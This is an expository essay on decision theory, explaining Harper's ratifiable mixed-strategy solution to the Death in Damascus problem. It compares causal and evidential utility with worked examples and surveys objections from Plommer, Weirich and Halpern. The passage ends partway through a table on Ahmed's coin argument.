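# Harper's Use of Ratifiable Mixed Strategies to Resolve Death in Damascus

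## Death in Damascus and the idea of a ratifiable choice

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory, the study of what a person with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. A man must spend tomorrow in one of two cities. Death has already picked one of them to visit, based on a reliable forecast of where the man will be, and the man dies if they meet. Deciding on either city is therefore evidence that Death will be there. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the problem in 1978. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) proposed that the man should let chance pick the city, because every other choice gives him a reason to reverse it. The proposal combines causal decision theory, which Gibbard and Harper had helped to found, with Richard Jeffrey's idea about which decisions a person can stand by.

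### The story

The tale is much older than its use in philosophy. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, dates versions of it, set in various cities, to the ninth century and probably earlier. Somerset Maugham told it in his play *Sheppey*, and the title of John O'Hara's novel *Appointment in Samarra* alludes to it.

In Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978), a man runs into Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, recovers, and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." That night the terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks at the door of the room where the man is hiding. The man says he thought Death would be looking in Damascus. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man there because he knew they were due to meet in Aleppo.

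In the tale, the man's mistake is due to ignorance. Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by removing that ignorance. In their version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book that gives a time and a place, and that a person dies if and only if the book correctly states the city he will be in at that time. The entries are made weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man has an entry for tomorrow. He therefore takes his being in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow as strong evidence that the book lists that city. Nothing he does tonight can change the entry. Harper adds that Death doesn't cheat, so Death won't change plans at the last minute to follow him.

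### Two ways to value an act

In a table, Harper assigns a utility of -100 to meeting Death and 0 to a reprieve. These utilities measure how much the man values each outcome.

| | Death seeks him in Damascus | Death seeks him in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | -100 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | -100 |

The columns are states, the facts outside the man's control that determine how each act turns out. An act's value is the weighted average of its row, with a weight for each state. Decision theorists disagree about which weights to use.

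Evidential utility: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Causal utility: U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the utility of doing act A when state S holds, and the sum runs over all the states. P(S) is the probability the person now gives to S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S on the supposition that he chooses A. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest V, and causal decision theory the act with the highest U. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Gibbard and Harper took V to measure how welcome the news of an act would be, and U to measure how well the act serves one's goals. In their own formula for U, as Dorst presents it in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, the weight on S is the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would hold." When the act has no influence on the state, as with an entry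 made weeks ago, that conditional is exactly as probable as S, and the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

Suppose Death's predictions are right 99 times in 100, whichever city the man ends up in. Then:

V(stay) = 0.99 × (-100) + 0.01 × 0 = -99

V(go) = 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (-100) = -99

For the evidential theorist there is no paradox here, as Harper grants. The man has two equally bad options and may pick either.

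The causal calculation needs a different input, the man's present probability that Death will be in Damascus. Call it p.

U(stay) = -100p

U(go) = -100(1 - p)

Going is better when p is above 1/2, and staying is better when p is below it. At exactly 1/2, both acts are worth -50. The causal verdict therefore depends on what the man believes about Death when he calculates.

### Why no decision holds

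The predictor's reliability does not appear in those last two formulas, but it affects their values through p, because the man's beliefs about Death depend on his beliefs about what he will do. If q is the probability he assigns to staying, then p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 - q), which is above one half exactly when q is.

| His probability of staying (q) | Probability that Death is in Damascus (p) | U(stay) | U(go) | Better act |
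|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | -99 | -1 | go |
| 0.6 | 0.598 | -59.8 | -40.2 | go |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | -50 | -50 | tie |
| 0.3 | 0.304 | -30.4 | -69.6 | stay |
| 0 | 0.01 | -1 | -99 | stay |

Suppose the man begins the evening leaning slightly towards staying, with q at 0.6. He works out that going is better by about 20 points, so he starts to lean towards Aleppo, and q drops to 0.3. But if he is probably going to Aleppo, then the book probably lists Aleppo. Staying is now better by about 39 points, so he leans back towards staying. Making up his mind firmly widens the gap, because once he is certain of either choice, the other looks better by 98 points.

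The man's only new information, as Armendt points out, comes from his own deliberation. Armendt argues that the man cannot rationally escape by calculating once and acting on the result without reconsidering, because a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs a person has when he makes it. The man's belief that he is about to ride to Aleppo is highly relevant, since he knows about the book.

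The better-known Newcomb's problem has the same sort of predictor but does not raise this difficulty. A person can take just an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Her choice is evidence about its contents, just as the man's choice is evidence about the book. But taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off whatever the opaque box contains, so causal decision theory recommends taking both, whatever she comes to believe about the prediction. In Damascus, neither act is better in every state, and a change in the man's beliefs can reverse the ranking.

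In 1978, Gibbard and Harper attributed the instability to the case, not to causal decision theory. They have a point, because every plan the man makes is a sign of its own failure, and the flips in U follow from that. But their response gives little help to someone who has to decide where to be tomorrow. Causal theorists still discuss the question, and Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, describes the right response to cases of pure instability as an open problem.

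### Jeffrey's test

Harper took the idea of ratifiability from evidential decision theory. Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) ranks acts by evidential utility, which Jeffrey calls "desirability", and deliberately uses no notion of cause. Examples like Newcomb's problem then convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential utility is not always the one to choose, as Skyrms recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990). In Section 1.7 of the second edition (1983), Jeffrey tries to repair the theory, still without causes, by adding a requirement he named ratifiability.

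The idea of a ratifiable choice starts from the observation that deciding on an act and performing it are separate events. Someone may make a final decision to confess to a crime and then fail to do it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) quotes Jeffrey's examples of how this could happen, including a nonfatal cerebral haemorrhage. A secret dose of sodium pentothal could also make someone confess after deciding to keep quiet. Changing one's mind does not count as failing to carry out a decision in this sense, because the test concerns the final decision.

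Once the two events are separate, a person can suppose that he has decided on A and ask, from that position, how good it would be to perform A and how good it would be to perform something else. Write A* for the final decision to do A, as Sobel does. The decision is ratifiable if

V(A | A*) ≥ V(B | A*) for every alternative B,

where V(B | A*) is the evidential utility of performing B, worked out with the probabilities he would have after deciding on A. Jeffrey's informal version was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

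Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to handle cases like the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners can each confess or keep silent. If both confess, each gets four years, and if both keep silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. But if each sees his own choice as strong evidence of the other's, silence has an evidential utility of about -1 and confession about -4. Without the ratifiability requirement, Jeffrey's theory therefore recommends silence, which he thought was bad advice.

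A prisoner who supposes that he has decided to confess will be nearly sure that the other is confessing too. If failing to carry out his decision would tell him nothing about the other prisoner, he will remain nearly sure of this whether or not he actually confesses. Confessing is then worth about -4 and silence about -10, so the decision to confess is ratifiable. If he supposes instead that he has decided on silence, he will be nearly sure that the other is silent. Confessing is then worth about 0 and silence about -1, so the decision to keep silent is not ratifiable. Given the supposed decision, his actual performance provides no further evidence about the other prisoner, so evidential utility ranks the two performances just as causal utility would. Ratifiability also gives the causal answer in Newcomb's problem, where Skyrms shows that taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act.

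This reasoning assumes that one prisoner's failure to carry out his decision is not evidence about what the other will do. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision is likely to affect the other in the same way. Each prisoner's act is then evidence about the other's even after he has decided, and silence becomes the only ratifiable choice. Jeffrey still thought confession was the right choice, and by the time the second edition was ready he had given up the claim that ratifiability deals with every such case.

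Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's variant is plausible, since it is unclear why a haemorrhage would strike both prisoners or neither, and offers another example. A man in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He also believes that a subliminal message flashes on the screen only when there is popcorn left, and that he would go for some only under its influence. It is sensible for him to stay in his seat. But if he supposes that he has finally decided to stay, the news that he was going after all would suggest that the message had influenced him, and so that there was popcorn left. Given the decision to stay, going has the higher evidential utility, so the sensible decision fails Jeffrey's test. I find this case more damaging than van Fraassen's because it needs no unlikely coincidence between two people.

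### Neither city passes

Suppose the man has finally decided to stay in Damascus. Death has very probably foreseen this, so the probability that the book lists Damascus is 0.99. Suppose also that a slip, such as his camel bolting for Aleppo with him on it, would give no evidence about which city the book lists. Then V(stay | stay*) is -99 and V(go | stay*) is -1, so the decision to stay is not ratifiable, because going is better by 98 points. The table is symmetrical, so the decision to go fails by the same amount.

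Van Fraassen's worry has more force here than it had with the prisoners, though. The book in the story records where the man will be, which need not be where he decides to be. If the predictions are good enough to account for the bolting camel, then his turning up in Aleppo is strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, whatever he had decided. In that case V(go | stay*) is also -99, so the two performances tie, and a tie is enough to pass. Strictly applied, Jeffrey's test would make both cities ratifiable, even though a man who has decided to stay still has good reason to expect Death in Damascus.

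Skyrms observes that Jeffrey never precisely defined ratifiability within his own system, and that a workable definition must first identify the states that the person cannot influence. That requires causal judgment, which Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. Harper accepts this requirement and counts an act as ratifiable if no alternative has higher causal utility on the supposition that the act has been chosen. The state probabilities are now the same for both acts, so the camel makes no difference. Supposing that the man stays, staying is worth -99 and going is worth -1. Supposing that he goes, the figures are reversed, so neither act is ratifiable. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, reaches the same conclusion.

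Skyrms considers a problem of the same form, the Mean Demon, in which a demon predicts a person's act and arranges for that act to go badly. Someone who is certain that she will maximise causal utility, and who knows how she would break a tie, can work out that she will perform a ratifiable act. No act is ratifiable against the Mean Demon, so she cannot consistently be certain both that she will maximise causal utility and of how she would break a tie. The man in Damascus is in the same position if the two cities are his only options, and a rule that permits only ratifiable acts rules out both cities. Harper responded by adding another option, a mixed act that leaves the choice of city to chance.

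## Harper's solution, step by step

### Death as an opponent

Harper turns the story into a zero-sum game between the man and Death, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Each player may pick a city or let chance pick it with fixed probabilities. The man's payoff is still -100 if he meets Death and 0 if he does not.

In a game of this kind, neither player's move can influence the other's. Harper represents this with "chance hypotheses", each of which gives Death a definite chance of being in Damascus tomorrow, such as 1, 0.7 or 0. The man does not know which hypothesis is true, but his choice is evidence about it. If he stays, he will be nearly certain that Death's chance of being in Damascus is 1. But on that hypothesis, the chance is 1 whether he stays or goes.

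Harper also describes a game in which a player is certain that her opponent's move will have the same number as her option. Her first option gives her 3 if he makes his first move and 0 if he makes his second. Her second option gives her 10 and 2, respectively. Her first option therefore has an evidential utility of 3, and her second only 2. Harper says she should take the second, which gives her more against either move. She shouldn't ignore the outcomes she is sure won't happen, because switching options wouldn't change her opponent's move.

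Harper uses chance hypotheses partly because some philosophers had found causal decision theory's reliance on counterfactual conditionals "spooky." Game theorists who allow mixed strategies (their term for mixed acts) already accept chances of this sort, so causal decision theorists can use them too.

### The definition and the rule

To define ratifiability, Harper needs the value of one act given the beliefs that go with choosing another:

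U_A(A′) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A′, S)

The subscript A means that the man evaluates A′ using the beliefs he has on the supposition that he chooses A. If A′ is a mixed act, u(A′, S) is the average of the pure acts' utilities in state S, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. An act A is ratifiable if U_A(A) ≥ U_A(A′) for every alternative A′.

Jeffrey's test uses evidential utility even after the decision, so performing an act can still provide new evidence about the state. Harper rules this out by using the same probabilities, P(S | A), for every act he compares. He had already argued that his formulation was better than Jeffrey's in *Ratifiability and Causal Decision Theory* (1985), a commentary on papers by Ellery Eells and Teddy Seidenfeld.

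The difference matters in Sobel's cinema example, where Jeffrey's test rejects the man's sensible decision not to go for popcorn. Staying is ratifiable on Harper's definition, because supposing that he stays in his seat makes him nearly sure that there is no popcorn, and going would then be a wasted trip. But going is ratifiable too, because supposing that he goes makes him nearly sure that the hidden message has flashed and that there is popcorn.

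A person can still use Harper's rule to choose between them. He sets aside every unratifiable act and, from those left, chooses one with the highest unconditional causal utility, calculated with his current beliefs. The man in the cinema now thinks there is almost certainly no popcorn, so he should stay in his seat. If no act is ratifiable, the rule gives no recommendation.

Weirich objects to using present beliefs in this way. His example is Skyrms's Nice Demon, in which a demon predicts which of two acts a person will choose and rewards her only if the prediction is correct, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. If she currently thinks it more than two-thirds likely that the demon predicted the first act, that act has the higher unconditional utility, so Harper's rule selects it. Weirich thinks she should take the second, because her present probabilities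 will be out of date once she decides. He has a point about the demon, but the remedy can't simply be to rank ratifiable acts by their value on the supposition that one chooses them, because that ranking would wrongly have the man in the cinema go out for popcorn.

### Why the half-and-half act passes

Suppose the man tosses a fair coin, staying in Damascus on heads and going to Aleppo on tails. If Death is in Damascus, the toss has an expected value of ½ × (-100) + ½ × 0 = -50, and the same is true if Death is in Aleppo. No other act guarantees an expected value this high. If the man stays with a probability x greater than one half, for example, his expected value is -100x if Death goes to Damascus, which is less than -50.

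Ratifiability depends on what the man believes about Death, but the guarantee does not. The next table shows each act's value, supposing that he chooses the coin.

| Probability that Death is in Damascus, given the coin | Stay | Go | Toss the coin | Is the coin ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -50 | -50 | -50 | yes |
| 0.6 | -60 | -40 | -50 | no |
| 1 | -100 | 0 | -50 | no |

Tossing the coin is ratifiable only if the man thinks that, given that he chooses to toss it, Death is equally likely to be in either city. If he is certain that Death will respond to that choice by going to Damascus, then going to Aleppo is safe and therefore better than tossing.

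Harper assumes that Death can foresee which mixture the man chooses but not how the coin lands. Death therefore has a one-in-two chance of meeting the man in either city, so Death's interests don't determine where the man should expect him to go. Harper gives a rule for this in his discussion of another example, where he takes the probability of a state given a mixed act to be the average of its probabilities given the pure acts, weighted by the mixture. If Death's predictions are right 99 times in 100, the probability that he goes to Damascus given the coin toss is ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.01, which is exactly one half. If the predictions are perfect, the same rule gives the matching assumption that Death seeks the man in Damascus with probability x when the man stays there with probability x.

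Uneven mixtures are not ratifiable. Suppose the man plans to stay in Damascus with probability 0.6. Under the matching assumption, this plan is worth 0.6 × (-60) + 0.4 × (-40) = -52, while going to Aleppo is worth -40. Harper lets the man assume something worse, that Death will certainly go to Damascus if the man is more likely to stay than to leave. The plan is then worth -60 and going to Aleppo is worth 0. Under either assumption, only the half-and-half act is ratifiable, so Harper's rule selects it.

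Tossing the coin is the only permissible choice because the ratifiability requirement excludes both cities, not because tossing has a higher causal utility. Once the man has settled on the coin, staying, going and tossing all have a causal utility of -50. An evidential theorist who accepts Harper's assumptions about Death has a more direct reason to toss the coin, since tossing has an evidential utility of -50 and each city has one of -99.

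### Five points for staying

In Harper's next example, the man's mother lives in Damascus, and the chance to visit her adds 5 to the value of staying, wherever Death goes.

| | Death seeks him in Damascus | Death seeks him in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | -95 | 5 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | -100 |

With 99% reliable predictions, the evidential utility is -94 for staying and -99 for going, so evidential decision theory now recommends staying. Under causal decision theory, staying is still unratifiable, because a man who decides to stay expects Death to be in Damascus. The philosopher Reed Richter argued that evidential decision theory was clearly superior in cases like this one.

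Harper's answer is again to toss a fair coin. If Death is in Damascus, the toss has an expected value of ½ × (-95) + ½ × 0 = -47.5. If Death is in Aleppo, the expected value is ½ × 5 + ½ × (-100), which is also -47.5. No other mixture guarantees a higher expected value. Harper adds that a man who keeps recalculating will also settle at a probability of one half for staying, as he did in the version without his mother.

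That last claim does not hold under the matching assumption, as a calculation from Harper's table shows. If p is the probability that Death is in Damascus, then:

U(stay) = -95p + 5(1 - p) = 5 - 100p

U(go) = -100(1 - p) = 100p - 100

When p is 0.5, staying is worth -45 and going is worth -50, so a man who is evenly divided has a reason to lean towards Damascus. The two acts are equal only when p is 0.525, and each is then worth -47.5. If Death matches the man's probabilities, deliberation settles at 0.525, and the fair coin is not ratifiable.

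An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only his own. If both players mix in equilibrium, each one's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between the two cities. The man's visit to his mother is worth 5 wherever Death goes, so it does not affect which city Death should prefer to search, and the man still makes Death indifferent by staying in Damascus with probability 0.5. But the visit makes Damascus more attractive to the man, so Death must be there with probability 0.525 to leave him indifferent. In a note on his own uneven version of the problem, Weirich gives a similar pair of strategies, with probabilities of one half each for the chooser and 5/9 and 4/9 for the predictor.

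Harper's figure can be defended if the man believes that Death will choose the best response to any mixture. He then expects Death to go to Damascus for certain when his probability of staying is above one half, and to Aleppo when it is below, so his deliberation does turn back at one half. At exactly one half, Death is indifferent and may go to Damascus with probability 0.525, and the fair coin is ratifiable if the man expects this. Harper argues in this way about Death but switches to matching for his next example. The two assumptions give the same answer in the original problem because both ways of avoiding Death are worth 0 there, which makes the man's equilibrium strategy the same as Death's. In the variant, the choice of assumption affects which mixture is ratifiable, but simply staying is not ratifiable on either assumption.

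### Richter's partners

Richter supported his argument with a game between two partners who want the same thing. Each chooses between two options, here labelled cautious and bold, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | Partner is cautious | Partner is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 100 |
| Bold | 100 | -1000 |

Each partner expects the other to choose as she does, though neither can influence the other. The cautious option is unratifiable, although Richter thought it was obviously right because it avoids the loss of 1,000. A player who supposes that she has chosen it expects her partner to be cautious too, and being bold would then bring her 100 instead of 10.

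Harper extends the expectation of similarity to mixed acts, so that a player who is cautious with probability x expects her partner to be cautious with the same probability. The two options are equally good when

10x + 100(1 - x) = 100x - 1000(1 - x),

which gives x = 1100/1190, or about 0.9244. Each option is then worth about 16.8. Both partners will be bold, and suffer the loss, only about once in 175 plays, provided that their chance devices work independently.

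In Damascus, one could see the coin as only a way out of an impasse, but here the mixture also has a higher expected payoff than the act Richter recommended, 16.8 against 10. It is also the best act by evidential standards. If the partner always matches the player's probability x, the player's expected payoff is 10x² + 200x(1 - x) - 1000(1 - x)², which is highest at the same value, x = 0.9244. An evidential theorist who can randomise should therefore also reject the purely cautious option, so the game no longer counts in favour of evidential decision theory.

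### Skyrms's shell game

Skyrms devised a game that poses a harder problem for ratifiability itself. A person takes one of three shells and keeps the money under it. A very good predictor has already placed the money based on which shell he expects her to take. The amounts are in dollars.

| | Shell 1 predicted | Shell 2 predicted | Shell 3 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
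| Take shell 2 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Take shell 3 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

If she takes shell 2, she should expect $100 under shell 3, and if she takes shell 3, she should expect $200 under shell 2. Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act. A rule that permits only ratifiable acts would therefore have her take ten cents. But Harper calculates that one of the other shells has a higher causal utility unless she is more than 99.86% sure that the predictor expected shell 1.

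She can do better with a mixed act. Suppose she takes shell 2 with probability x and shell 3 otherwise, and believes the predictor's probabilities match hers. The two shells are equally good when 10x + 200(1 - x) = 100x + 20(1 - x), which gives x = 2/3. Each is then worth about $73.30 and shell 1 is worth nothing, so the mixture is ratifiable.

Shell 1 is also still ratifiable, so the choice between it and the mixture depends on the second half of Harper's rule. Weirich reports that Skyrms has the person start with a probability of one third for taking each shell. If she also thinks the three predictions are equally likely, the unconditional causal utility is about three cents for shell 1 and $60 for the mixture, so Harper's rule selects the mixture.

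With the same beliefs, though, simply taking shell 2 has an unconditional utility of $70. Under ordinary causal decision theory, a person would choose it, but Harper's rule forbids it because it is unratifiable. Harper admits that letting ratifiability override maximisation is radical. He defends it by arguing that committing to an unratifiable act gives a person evidence that the commitment is irrational. The shell game makes the restriction easier to accept, since the person gives up $10 of expected value by her present beliefs but does not end up with a dime.

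Weirich gives a different ratifiable mixture, with a probability of one half each for shells 2 and 3. He assumes a predictor who cares only about being right, and who is therefore indifferent between the two predictions when the shells are equally likely. The predictor's equilibrium probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. This disagreement has the same source as the disagreement between 0.5 and 0.525. Under matching, Weirich's mixture fails because shell 2 would be worth $105 and shell 3 only $60. Harper concedes that a person's beliefs about mixed acts need not follow the matching pattern and may depend on what the predictor wants. But he maintains that no such beliefs make simply taking shell 2, or simply taking shell 3, a reasonable solution.

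### Randomising without a coin

Harper thinks the man in Damascus can choose the half-and-half act even if he has no coin. The man's reasoning keeps pushing his probability of staying back towards one half. This value is a deliberation fixed point, meaning that further deliberation gives him no reason to change it. Harper argues that if this reasoning shapes the man's intentions, it turns him into a chance device. If someone forced him to choose, or if he chose on a whim, his objective chance of staying would be one half.

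Whether he reaches the fixed point depends on how cautiously he changes his mind. Harper cites a rule of Skyrms's for updating the probability of each act:

new P(A) = (k × old P(A) + excess(A)) / (k + the sum of all the excesses)

The excess of an act is how far its causal utility exceeds the average for the man's present mixture of inclinations, or zero if it doesn't. k measures his caution. Suppose he starts with a 0.6 probability of staying and gives the same probability to Death being there. Staying is worth -60, going -40 and the average is -52, so going has an excess of 12. If k is 100, his probability of staying falls to about 0.54, then to 0.52, and approaches one half. If k is 1, it falls to about 0.05, jumps to 0.99 and keeps swinging.

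In an appendix to Harper's *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), Skyrms proves that smooth deliberation in continuous time reaches the fixed point in any problem with this structure. The proof requires that the man begin uncertain and that the probability of the better act always rise. It does not cover deliberation that proceeds in jumps. In another appendix to the chapter, Sona Ghosh simulates a related problem about whether to shoot a despot. With a rule equivalent to Skyrms's at k = 1, the probability of shooting ended up alternating between about 0.07 and 0.86. The probability settled when Ghosh made each successive adjustment smaller.

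Even a man who reaches the fixed point may not be a fair chance device. He could sincerely believe he has an even chance of staying, yet always stay out of habit when he had to choose. His objective chance of staying would then be 1, and a good judge of character could know it. Harper's condition that reasoning must shape the man's intentions excludes this case, but the man may be unable to check whether he meets it.

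The variant with the mother raises a further difficulty. Under the matching assumption, deliberation leads the man to stay with probability 0.525. If Death instead chooses the best response to that probability, Death will go to Damascus and the man's expected utility will be about -49.9, which is worse than the -47.5 that tossing a coin would have guaranteed him.

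## When randomising is foreseen, costly or impossible

Harper's solution works only if Death cannot foresee the result of the randomising, whether the man uses a coin or his own wavering mind. The man must also be able to randomise without penalty. Critics have dropped each of these assumptions.

### A Death who foresees the coin

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, distinguishes a predictor of the mixture ("type-2"), which foresees only the probabilities a person chooses, from a predictor of the final act ("type-1"), which also foresees the act that chance selects. Harper's Death is a predictor of the mixture. Plommer argues that no mixed act is ratifiable against a predictor of the final act.

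Suppose Death foresees perfectly where the man will end up, and the man supposes that he has chosen to toss a fair coin. He doesn't know how it will land, so he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Simply staying or simply going is then worth -50, but tossing the coin is worth -100, because Death will be waiting in whichever city it selects. The same problem arises for uneven mixtures. If the man stays with probability x, where x is strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture is worth -100, staying is worth -100x and going is worth -100(1 - x), so both are better than the mixture.

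Plommer uses a bet about pets to explain how a mixture of two acts, each worth -50, can be worth -100. An animal shelter tosses a coin to decide whether to send a woman two cats or two dogs. Either way, the animals are brothers called Tom and Tim. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. Her friend proposes that Tom's species should determine which bet she makes. If Tom is a cat, she must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, she must bet that Tim is a cat. She is then certain to lose. Averaging the values of the two fair bets is misleading because the event that selects her bet is correlated with the event that settles it. The man's coin is correlated with Death's location in the same way.

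In Plommer's main example, a game show contestant may open one of two boxes. One contains $100, and she gets an extra $10 if she opens box A. The host has tried to put the $100 in the box she won't open. If he foresees only her mixture, she can make a ratifiable choice by opening A with probability 11/20, since each box is then worth $55 to her. If he foresees which box she will actually open, she never finds the $100, so the same mixture is worth 11/20 × $10 = $5.50, while each box is still worth $55.

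The argument does not depend on perfect prediction. Plommer proves it for any problem with two acts and two states in which neither pure act is ratifiable and each final act is equally strong evidence about the state whatever mixture produced it. Let M be the act of staying with probability x and going otherwise. Then:

U_M(M) = x × U_stay(stay) + (1 - x) × U_go(go)

U_M(stay) = x × U_stay(stay) + (1 - x) × U_go(stay)

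The two lines differ only in their last terms. Because going is unratifiable, U_go(stay) is higher than U_go(go), so staying for certain beats the mixture. Going for certain also beats it, by a parallel calculation. If predictions are right 99 times in 100, the fair coin is worth -99 and each city is worth -50.

The independence assumption in Harper's 1986 paper suggests a reply to Plommer, although Harper did not give this reply himself. On his chance hypotheses, the man's choice makes no difference to where Death is, so a fair toss seems to keep its guaranteed value of -50. The coin would then tie with the two cities and pass the test.

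The reply fails because it treats the coin's result as unrelated to Death's location. The next table avoids this mistake by dividing the states according to both where Death is and how the coin would land, neither of which the man's choice influences.

| | Death in Damascus, coin selects Damascus | Death in Damascus, coin selects Aleppo | Death in Aleppo, coin selects Damascus | Death in Aleppo, coin selects Aleppo |
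|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | -100 | -100 | 0 | 0 |
| Go | 0 | 0 | -100 | -100 |
| Toss | -100 | 0 | 0 | -100 |
| Probability given the toss, if Death foresees only the mixture | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability given the toss, if Death foresees the result | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The toss is worth -50 with the first set of probabilities and -100 with the second, while each city is worth -50 with both. Harper therefore needs the coin's result to have no causal influence on where Death is and to provide no evidence about it. He gets the second condition only by assuming that Death cannot foresee the result.

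Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how Death makes his predictions. Harper suggests that Death may rely on an accurate reading of the man's character and circumstances, from which he could predict that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land. Plommer thinks the point of the story is that nobody can cheat Death, and that point would be lost if the man could escape half the time by tossing a coin. The appointment book supports Plommer's interpretation, since it lists a city and not a plan. Harper's solution works for a less powerful Death, who cannot predict how the coin will land.

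Plommer's argument is less convincing where the state is a trait rather than a prediction. In Andy Egan's example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He doubts that he is one, but pressing would be strong evidence that he is. Pressing is worth -100 if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and not pressing is worth 0. Plommer calculates that a plan to press with probability 1/22 is worth about -4.3, although pressing and not pressing are each worth 0 to someone who has adopted that plan. One could object that if Paul let a die decide, the result would be unrelated to his mental health. Plommer answers that he is discussing a version of the case in which the final act remains evidence of psychopathy however Paul reaches it. He can stipulate this, but it is hard to see how a die's result could depend on whether Paul is a psychopath.

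If Death can predict the final act, regret also returns after the toss. Suppose the toss selects Damascus. The man now expects Death to be there, so he wants to leave. Plommer considers this a serious objection to how two later causal theorists, Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace, use mixed decisions. The man in Harper's version avoids this problem because Death could not foresee the result, so it gives him no evidence about where Death is. Both cities are still worth -50 to him, so he has no reason to go against the result, but no particular reason to follow it either.

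### When the man cannot randomise

Weirich objects that randomising may be impossible, for instance if the world is deterministic. Harper's rule then gives the man in Damascus no recommendation. Harper accepts this, calling cases with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and saying he has "no qualms" about causal decision theory not recommending any act in them.

That defence does not cover Skyrms's shell game, where the rule does recommend taking the ten cents when mixed acts are unavailable. Weirich thinks that both problems have rational choices and that a complete theory should identify them.

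His own rule starts from the idea that an objection to an act loses its force if acting on the objection leads back to the same act. Suppose a person has chosen A, and B then has a higher causal utility. B "opposes" A only if no path leads from B back to A. A path is a series of acts in which each looks at least as good as the one before, supposing the person has chosen the one before. The rule discards every act that some alternative opposes. From those left, it selects the act with the highest expected utility, supposing the person chooses it.

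In the Damascus case, the objection to each city leads back to that city, so both pass the first stage. With the original payoffs they tie at about -100, and the man may choose either. If his mother lives in Damascus, staying is worth about -95, and the rule selects staying. The rule also selects a pure act in Weirich's own uneven version. In the shell game it selects shell 3, which contains $20 if the predictor foresees that choice.

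Weirich's rule remains causal in Newcomb's problem, where this matters most. Taking both boxes opposes taking one, because someone who has settled on both never has a reason to return to one. The rule also gives advice where Harper's gives none, but some of that advice looks wrong. Its second stage is less secure, since its way of ranking acts appears to recommend that the man in Sobel's cinema go out for popcorn.

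### When randomising has a price

Randomising may be possible but expensive. Richter pointed out in 1984 that a charge for it can leave a person with no ratifiable act, as Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, reports. Halpern proves that a ratifiable act always exists under two conditions, provided that the numbers of pure acts and states are finite:

1. In each state, a mixed act leads to the outcomes of the pure acts with the mixture's probabilities, and to nothing else. This excludes any extra cost for randomising.
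2. The probabilities of the states given a mixed act follow the averaging rule that Harper uses.

For each mixture, Halpern considers the set of acts that would be best for someone who had chosen it. The two conditions ensure that the values of these acts change continuously with the mixture. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one mixture belongs to its own set of best acts, which makes it ratifiable.

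The second condition can fail even when randomising is free. Halpern imagines a predictor who puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he expects a person not to take. If he expects her to randomise, he puts the money in the red box. Supposing that she randomises, she would therefore rather take the red box. But supposing that she takes either box, she expects the money to be in the other, so she has no ratifiable act.

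Plommer's version of Death violates the first condition. If Death is in Damascus, a fair toss should give the man an even chance of dying, but Death is there only when the coin will send the man there too. Halpern's theorem is therefore compatible with Plommer's argument.

A charge also violates the first condition. Halpern illustrates this with a result about rock-paper-scissors that he proved with Rafael Pass. Without a charge, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. With even a tiny charge for randomising, there is no equilibrium. A player who randomises would do better to choose a single best reply to the opponent's strategy, which does at least as well before the charge and avoids the charge. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium either, because a player who lost or drew could have won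 with a different move.

Harper describes such cases as pathological. Halpern rejects this description because randomising takes mental effort and so often has a cost. This objection is strong, because a problem that has a clear solution when a coin toss is free should not become too strange for rational advice when the toss costs a penny.

### Ahmed's coin

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) uses a fee for randomising to argue against causal decision theory. Lu sets out Ahmed's argument in *On Dicing with Death* (2018) before attacking it. The man has met Death in Damascus as before. For a small fee, a merchant offers to toss a fair coin that will decide where the man goes. Death has predicted whether the man will accept and, if he refuses, which city he will choose, but Death cannot predict how the coin will land.

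Suppose the fee is 1, so the man gets -1 if he pays and survives and -101 if he pays and dies. The next table gives the value of each option when he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city.

| | Causal utility | Evidential utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | -50 | about -100 |
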